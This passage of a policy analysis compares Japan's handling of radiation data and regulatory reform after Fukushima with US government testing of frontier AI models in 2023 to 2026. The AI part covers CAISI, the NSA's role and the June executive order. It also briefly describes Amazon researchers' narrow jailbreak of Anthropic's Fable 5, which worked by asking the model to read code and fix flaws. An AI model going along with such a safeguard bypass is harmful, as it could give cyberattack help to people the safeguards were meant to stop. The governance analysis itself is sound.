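The science ministry had begun planning to measure radiation from the air on 12 March. A military helicopter landed at the meeting point at about 13:00 and left ten minutes later because the monitoring staff had not arrived. The staff arrived by 14:30. The ministry and the crew later gave different accounts of the agreed time. The ministry made its first successful flight on 25 March.

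By then an American aircraft had measured the radiation. The US Energy Department's flights began on 17 March, and DOE/NNSA later published the readings as a dataset. Japan's Foreign Ministry passed the resulting maps to NISA on 18 and 20 March and also sent them to the science ministry. Neither body passed them to the prime minister's office or the NSC, according to the newspaper report *Government ignored U.S. radiation monitoring data in days after 3/11*. A cabinet minister confirmed in 2012 that the authorities had failed to disclose the data, as Reuters reported in *Japanese authorities sat on data showing radiation spread*.

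The inquiry's final report is more favorable to the science ministry. On 21 March the ministry asked the Foreign Ministry to send the maps to the NSC. The United States had reportedly wanted the maps kept confidential, so the science ministry also asked the United States to publish them, which it did around 22 March. Even on this account, the NSC, which was responsible for evaluating radiation data, went without the best available map for about three days after NISA received it. The American survey also showed the value of an independent source, since its aircraft did not depend on the plant's broken data link. The science ministry found that the maps agreed with ground measurements.

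### What better sharing could have changed

Defenders of the ministries argue that without release data, SPEEDI's forecasts were too weak a basis for moving thousands of people, and that a forecast that was wrong about the wind could have sent them into danger. The parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC (2012), shared some of these doubts. According to Chino's summary, it thought the forecasts had limited value for evacuation decisions and wanted better emergency monitoring instead. The government committee, a private inquiry and the government itself disagreed. The government told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it should have used the forecasts as a guide and published them from the start (quoted in Isotope News, 2014).

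Chino compared the forecasts with readings that the prefecture recovered from its monitoring posts and published in 2012. On 12, 15 and 16 March, the forecasts followed the plume's changes of direction with a delay of up to about three hours. They did poorly in nearly calm weather on the mornings of 12 and 13 March. Chino worked at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and had co-written an early report on SPEEDI, so he was not a neutral judge, but anyone can check the measurements he used. The comparison's main limit is that officials in March 2011 did not have those measurements and could not know how far to trust each forecast.

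On the first night, the forecasts would have changed little, because they showed radiation blowing out to sea and the government was already evacuating people on all sides of the plant. Publishing them also would not have fixed the telephone failures, and most municipalities learned of the evacuation orders from television and other media.

The best opportunity to warn Namie was on 15 March. At 6:51 the economy ministry's emergency centre received a forecast of heavy contamination to the northwest. The evacuees who the inquiry said were in the plume's path set out about eight hours later. A warning could have led Namie's residents to leave earlier or take another road. They needed it in time to move, because staying in Tsushima would not have been safe.

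The failure's effect on health is harder to establish. In late March, officials checked children's thyroids in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate and found none above the screening level. These checks did not specifically cover the people who had left Namie on 15 March.

Earlier sharing would have done less to speed up later evacuations. By 18 March the NSC knew from ground measurements that doses in some places more than 30 km from the plant exceeded 10 millisieverts, the guideline for staying indoors. Two days later it decided that levels would fall and the zones could stay as they were. On 29 March it estimated that people in the worst areas had received about 21 millisieverts since 15 March, even allowing for the protection of wooden houses, but the guidelines called for evacuation only at 50. The guidelines assumed a short release. The government did not designate a new zone, based on 20 millisieverts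 in a year, until 22 April, and residents then had about a month to leave. Most of this delay came from unsuitable thresholds, so the American maps would not have prevented it.

Some of the worst communication failures occurred within a single organisation. About 130 patients, many of them bedridden, remained at Futaba Hospital after the evacuation of 12 March. Police told staff at the prefecture's emergency centre about the patients' condition, but the staff did not tell their colleagues, who chose a high school as the patients' shelter. Four patients died at the hospital before the evacuation was complete.

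### The reform of 2012

Japan replaced NISA and the NSC with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. The ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident notes that the NRA was independent of the part of government that promoted nuclear power. The United States had separated regulation from promotion in 1975. Japan's law also restricted NRA staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Japanese officials commonly rotate between posts, and a regulator who expects to return to the economy ministry has a reason not to offend it.

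The Nuclear Regulation Authority took over the SPEEDI forecasting system and the coordination of radiation monitoring, so the body that evaluates the data also controls much of its collection. This change was more relevant than removing the regulator from the economy ministry. That removal would not by itself have got the forecasts to Namie, because the science ministry and the Nuclear Safety Commission were outside the economy ministry and did not publish them either.

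In 2014 the NRA decided to base evacuation on the reactor's condition and measured radiation, and to stop relying on SPEEDI. The decision was closer to the parliamentary inquiry's view of the forecasts than to the government committee's. Local authorities can still use dispersion models to improve their evacuation plans, with help from the national government, and JAEA (2021) describes work to speed up these models' calculations.

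The evidence on the NRA's independence is mixed. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, its first such refusal under the rules adopted after the accident. But in 2022 some of its staff met privately with economy ministry officials to discuss longer operating lives for reactors, before its commissioners had taken up the question.

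## The United States: which agency tests frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the United States has kept AI testing inside the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Japan ended a similar arrangement after Fukushima, when it took nuclear regulation away from its economy ministry. In spring 2026, White House security officials tried to give much of the testing to the intelligence agencies, and Commerce resisted. Commerce kept its testers, but the NSA's director gained the power to decide which models the government treats as especially capable of cyberattacks. Within days of that decision, administration officials had told Commerce's testers to stop publishing their findings.

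### How Commerce became the tester

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government when they were building advanced models and to share their test results. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Biden's direction. The department placed it in NIST.

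The institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public reporting of the results and left out other leading developers.

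A national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 then divided the testing by type of danger. The institute became the main contact for developers and ran voluntary tests. The NSA's AI Security Center would run classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks. The institute shared testing for chemical and biological risks with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. A company could therefore deal with one civilian office while people with security clearances did the classified testing.

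In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring these specialists together. Its first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. It was still meeting in May 2026, when NIST said that members gave regular feedback and that evaluators from other agencies could join the tests. As with Frontex's joint operations, each agency could lend its experts without giving up its own work. But the institute could only convene the other agencies and had no power to overrule them.

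President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. That June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that CAISI went on testing models after it was renamed, although many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. CAISI also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. The new administration wanted American companies to lead, so it valued CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models.

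### A director for four days

Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI in April 2026. He lost the job after four days. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided on someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. But the Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, that Burns was dropped because the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. The Pentagon had recently declared the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

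Neither account of Burns's departure involves a rival agency. If the Post is right, CAISI lost a director because of the administration's dispute with one company. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, and agencies were competing for access to it. In late April the NSA and CAISI had the model, but CISA, which defends civilian government networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

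### The agreements of 5 May and the missing web page

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's instructions, so it now had agreements with five developers. The agreements covered tests before and after release and allowed testing in classified settings. Developers often supplied versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

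CAISI took the announcement down on Friday 8 May. Rozen (2026) reports in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the page's address showed an error message the following Monday and later redirected to CAISI's home page. Neither Commerce nor the White House explained the removal to Rozen. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, CAISI's staff had orders to remove the page and did not know why. The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. CAISI continued to test models.

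The figure of more than 40 evaluations also comes from this announcement, in which NIST said CAISI had "completed" them, some on models that were still unreleased. CAISI had published far fewer results, so most of its work was already unavailable to the public before anyone ordered it to stop publishing. Its public reports included the two DeepSeek evaluations and the late-2024 tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it ran jointly with the British institute.

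### A testing centre for the intelligence agencies

The removal of the page was part of a larger dispute in which several offices had a stake. An insider described the dispute to the Washington Post as a "knife fight".

| Office | Stake in AI testing |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department (Howard Lutnick) | Promotes American industry and contains NIST and CAISI |
| Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House (Sean Cairncross) | Coordinates the government's cyber policy |
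| Office of Science and Technology Policy, in the White House (Michael Kratsios) | Advises the president on science and technology |
| Treasury (Scott Bessent) | Worries about attacks on banks |
| NSA, in the Defense Department | Breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones |
| CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security | Protects civilian networks |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies |

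Cairncross's office proposed a large centre, under the Director of National Intelligence, to evaluate new models. Commerce officials objected, according to a Post article of 11 May summarised in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). They argued that CAISI already had a working evaluation system and specialists with advanced degrees. They also thought companies would stop volunteering their models if the tester belonged to the intelligence services, and that other countries would see the testing as part of a weapons programme.

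The argument for the intelligence agencies was that they understand cyberattacks. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA early access to the most capable hacking tools. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Himes also wanted a role for Commerce. The NSA could have early access without running the tests, so this argument supports Himes's compromise better than it supports the proposed centre.

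The NSA's earlier influence on NIST's encryption standards gives companies some reason to be wary of it. But Commerce's warning about lost cooperation proved only partly correct. The NSA was already testing Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the NSA's parent, the Defense Department. A company might still let an intelligence agency use a finished model but refuse to give it an unreleased version that lacks safeguards.

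Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, objected to the centre for a different reason. Developers also worry that models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and the NSA is not expert in those. Uren concluded that the intelligence agencies should take part in assessments but not be in charge of them. The 2024 memorandum had arranged the work in much the same way.

The choice of agency would also affect how strict testing was. Some intelligence officials wanted to make testing mandatory, while CAISI's agreements were voluntary. In early May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that the government might test AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines. Within hours, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, posted that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

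### The signing that Trump cancelled

By 20 May the White House had a draft executive order. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described a voluntary scheme under which developers would share models with the government at least 90 days before release. Outsiders still did not know which agencies would run it. The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, with some executives already flying to Washington.

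*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation to David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who telephoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, dates the conversation to the previous evening and adds another possible reason, that the top executives could not attend. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a voluntary review could become compulsory, and that delay would help China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead.

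Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign. So did Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives, who had asked for compulsory testing a few days earlier. A former official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, 2026) that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which told the testers what to expect, and that agencies now felt ready to examine a model on their own. If so, the order was meant to make the testers less dependent on the developers, which would make them more likely to find what the developers had missed.

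Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the government would seek access with or without the order, but that without it, the government would use private channels and the terms would vary from case to case. They also took the drawbacks seriously. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that developers once released six models in three months, and it was doubtful that CAISI had enough staff to keep up with that pace.

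At that rate, a 90-day window would put about six models under review at once, and a 30-day window about two. Each model would get the same number of staff-days in both cases, because a team of fixed size would still have two new models to test every month. A shorter window mainly reduces the time for clearances, repeat tests and arguments about the results. It does more harm when several models arrive together.

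### What section 3 of the order provides

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. Section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", covers model testing.

The order gives the design work to the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the defense secretary) and CISA (acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security). It gives them 60 days and does not put any of them in charge of the others. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI had been running such tests since 2024.

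Section 3(a) requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The designers are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Under the next sentence, the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials. NIST and the Treasury help design the process but are not listed among those the director consults.

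"Such a determination" could mean the threshold itself or the verdict on a particular model. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, read it as a power to decide when developers may see the assessments. Under all three readings, the NSA's director makes the final decision. A company cannot refuse the label, though it can refuse to hand over its model. Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA makes the decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

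Under section 3(b), developers can ask whether a model is covered, give "the Federal Government" access to it, and help choose trusted partners for early use. The order does not specify which agency receives the model. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. Many news reports described this as 30 days before public release. Just Security considers that a mistake, because the partners might have the model to themselves indefinitely.

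Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes compulsory licensing or approval. The order also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service warned that developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

The order keeps the classified cyber tests that the 2024 memorandum gave the NSA, but takes away much of Commerce's control over the terms on which developers deal with the government. It does not address biological or chemical dangers, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking.

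### How the order differs from the May draft

Journalists disagreed about what the cancelled draft had offered Commerce. Gizmodo published the full text, so it is possible to compare the two.

| | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the tests and the framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | The same |
| Commerce's part in the design | The designers consult the director of NIST | The designers consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST |
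| Who makes the determination | The NSA's director | The same |
| Longest early access | 90 days | 30 days |
| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised |

The Next Web reported that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and set reporting requirements for companies, but the published text contains neither. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* presents the ban on licensing as new and the phrase "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology" as a new limit on the secretary. But the draft already ruled out licensing and included NIST's director among those to consult. The June order added the secretary. Earlier drafts may have differed from the leaked one, which would explain some of the confusion.

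Under the new wording, a cabinet member represents Commerce in the consultation instead of a technical director. This may help the department in a dispute, but it also puts an official responsible for business between the testers and the people they advise.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter window, and credits him and Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, with pushing for the ban on licensing. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR thought that Sacks had won the delay but lost overall, since Trump signed "practically the same document". The cancellation delayed the order by 12 days and cut the testing window by two-thirds. It barely changed the division of work between agencies, so the industry's influence explains the weaker terms better than agency rivalry does. Rivalry more plausibly explains why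 the order passed over an existing testing office.

### The end of public reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article. CAISI would keep testing and sharing its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

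One argument for the pause was security. Officials were increasingly worried that models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report might show attackers which model to use and for what. This argument applies much less to CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, because anyone could already download and test DeepSeek's models.

Budd objected on these grounds in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wrote that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models and that outside researchers built on its published work. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the two agencies work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible". Congress was asking about the halt again in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report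 carried by ABC News. CAISI had still not resumed publication in November.

The pause also weakened CAISI in its competition with other agencies. Agencies depend on their reputations, as Busuioc found in Europe. The NSA can build its reputation in secret briefings to people who control its budget, but a small measurement office like CAISI depends more on published work to attract scientists and persuade Congress to increase its budget.

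### A framework that outsiders could not read

The Journal had called the June order a win for both Bessent and Cairncross, but they soon disagreed. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross's head of policy was also about to leave, further reducing the administration's technical expertise. On 20 July, Commerce confirmed that Fall had resigned as CAISI's director after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

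In early August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not describe the framework or name the companies that had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classified the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official said the government had no duty to broadcast everything that was unclassified. Smaller developers therefore could not find out in advance what the government would expect from them.

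One limit that did become public was the exclusion of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The White House told major developers about it in August. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that on the same day Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted the whole world to adopt American open models. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The exclusion fits the administration's wish to promote open models better than it fits the order's concern with security.

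The NSA meanwhile wanted a wider role. Its deputy director said in late August that it wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the programme. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency's role in the programme as key.

The NSA also has its own reasons to want these models. On 5 June, three days after the testing order, Trump directed the security agencies in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The agency that judges whether a model is dangerous therefore also stands to gain from using it. The NSA has a similar conflict over software flaws. A dangerous ability might make it more eager both to obtain a model and to keep it from others, so the effect on its judgement is hard to predict.

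Signs of the second tendency had appeared by the end of the year. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported on the NSA's part in a dispute about AI and encryption, and compared it in some ways to "a secret regulatory regime".

### CAISI's staff and the White House

On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

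Two weeks later, the administration planned a more important change. Three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information, a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center, so the department had agreed to share control.

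Both may be true. If Lutnick made the offer in April, it came just before Commerce began to resist the proposed intelligence centre, and Commerce would have lost less by sharing the management of CAISI than by giving up the work. The events also fit Downs's rule that unresolved conflict shifts power upwards, since the White House took more direct control after its own offices and Commerce failed to agree. Trump had meanwhile appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate AI policy across the government. Clayton thus gained influence over AI policy without getting the testing centre that Cairncross's office had proposed.

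In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff would alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Japan's experience in 2011 gives some support to the second view, since the prime minister could not use radiation forecasts that never reached him. But because the arrangement was informal, testers would have no record to point to if someone ignored a warning.

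### Staff, money and results

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, the amount Congress provides. Transformer puts it at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received from a government technology fund and is spending over two years. Both sources put the British institute's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million. That institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

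These shortages would have limited CAISI even without any rivalry. Congress sets most of the budget, and the office was already small before the Trump administration. Leadership changes weakened it further. Between April and July, CAISI had two directors and then an acting director who also ran NIST, and in November it still had no permanent head. Staff had also left, although Transformer considered those who remained among the strongest technical experts in Washington.

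Results are harder to measure because the tests continued in private. Without CAISI's own reports, outsiders have little to judge it by except system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how they tested it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. The British testers may have found more because they had more people and money, or CAISI may have reported flaws that secrecy rules kept the developers from mentioning. The cards don't show which explanation is right.

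Developers do not appear to have withdrawn their cooperation. The number of companies with agreements rose from two in 2024 to five in May 2026, and in early June OpenAI publicly asked policymakers to strengthen CAISI. This counts against the prediction that companies will hold back if other agencies may see their material, since the May agreements openly allowed those agencies to join the evaluations. The evidence is weak, however, because companies that depend on the government for contracts and goodwill may not feel free to refuse, and because the government has not disclosed since August which companies take part or how much they hand over.

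Some private evaluators now have better access than government testers have traditionally had, and more freedom to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic describes giving six people from METR, a non-profit testing organisation, access similar to that of its own employees. The company can insist on narrow redactions but cannot block their reports. Its other outside evaluators see less and have fewer rights to publish. CAISI has advantages that METR lacks, including classified knowledge and colleagues who defend real networks, but METR can tell the public when it disagrees with a developer, which CAISI could not do in the second half of 2026. However, METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, so it is a poor substitute for a public tester if a company wants to conceal a problem.

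The NSA could also serve as a second tester alongside CAISI. CAISI was expected to keep working with other agencies, so the two may be correcting each other's results in private. No public evidence shows this. Landau's argument for redundancy depends on someone seeing both sets of results.

### Bills to protect or move CAISI

No statute establishes CAISI, so a president can change its duties or abolish it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in the last week of June, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. Members wanted more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center could then do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

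The same bill orders a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to a separate agency within the department. Some members of the committee have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce has a duty to promote growth. Energy has supercomputers and nuclear security expertise, and already works with AI companies. The Atomic Energy Commission's history is a reason for caution about moving CAISI to any agency that also promotes a technology, and moving it to the War Department would again put testing under an agency that wants to use the models it tests.

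A more ambitious proposal, the draft Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and have it license private organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also limit state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed those limits, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

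## The United States: how departments acted on dangerous models and incidents in 2026

CAISI had no power to stop a model's release, but two departments acted against Anthropic in 2026, for almost opposite reasons. In March the Pentagon excluded the company because it would not give the military enough freedom in using its models. In June the Commerce Department restricted two newer Anthropic models because officials thought hackers could use them too freely. The government's own tests do not appear to have decided either case.

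### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to drop those limits, but Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

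In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) point out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither post cited any legal authority. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that the Pentagon supplied two legal grounds a few days later and that Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The table also includes the Commerce Department's later export controls, which rested on a different law.

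| Measure | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation, 3 March | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the Pentagon's supply chain | A California judge blocked it on 26 March and ruled it illegal in August |
| Second Pentagon designation, 3 March | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on secure procurement | It stayed in force, and an appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September |
| Commerce export controls, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the export rules | Commerce eased them on 26 June and lifted them on 30 June |

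The courts disagreed about the risk. The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In Washington, two of three judges held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter its Claude models to keep them from doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A test of Claude's abilities could not have settled this dispute, because it was about contract terms and trust.

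The dispute still made cooperation on testing more awkward. On 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Washington court declined to suspend the second designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). So Anthropic was discussing its most capable model with security agencies while the Pentagon was removing its other products.

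### From Amazon's warning to Commerce's letter

Relations seemed to improve that spring. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic wanted to let use Mythos, and the company later said it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on the Washington Post, reports that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but security officials had lost trust in Anthropic. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next model.

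Anthropic released that model, Fable 5, on 9 June. It was a version of Mythos for the general public, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy raised it on a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback.

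White House officials sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Treasury does not oversee AI testing, but Bessent had led the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Amazon's large stake in Anthropic makes it unlikely that Jassy was simply trying to harm a competitor. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but nobody has said publicly who those callers were or what they wanted.

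On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met other officials to discuss the model. About six officials then took part in three calls with Amodei. The officials included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau runs export controls.

Anthropic and the government describe that day differently. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, and did not explain the threat. Officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only as a last resort. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Amodei had refused to act, and Sacks denied that the decision was related to the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

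Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls Amazon's jailbreak narrow, meaning that it works only in particular circumstances, whereas a universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests. According to the statement, the method was to ask the model to read certain code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic saw had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that if this was enough to recall a model, no developer could release one, because every known safeguard has gaps.

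Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask.

Officials answered that the bypass gave access to dangerous abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none was stronger than Mythos. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

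A testing office could have settled much of this by giving the same code to Fable and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, comparing the flaws each found, and checking whether either model could turn them into working attacks. CAISI was the obvious office for this, and according to Transformer it seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the takedown. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

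Kessler gave Congress a different account at a House hearing in July, saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce (S&P Global, 2026).

The order of events fits Transformer's account better. According to Anthropic, the government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch and let the release go ahead. The new information on 11 June came from Amazon, and the only technical check officials mentioned to reporters was the NSA's, which took less than a day. CAISI may have found something worrying that it never published, but then it is hard to see why the government waited for Amazon's call.

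### A law written for exports

Kessler also said that no other department had formally reviewed the decision. Commerce normally consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy about export licences, but it used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. Such a letter does not require the other departments' approval, so Lutnick could act within hours.

The law he used was poorly suited to the danger. The reason given in the letter was the risk of misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls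 to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Those terms would not have stopped an American criminal from using the jailbreak. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

Lawyers also doubted that the export rules covered the case. The models stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled, and users received only answers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a reply to someone abroad counts as an export. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Nobody tested this in court before Commerce withdrew the controls.

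### How access came back

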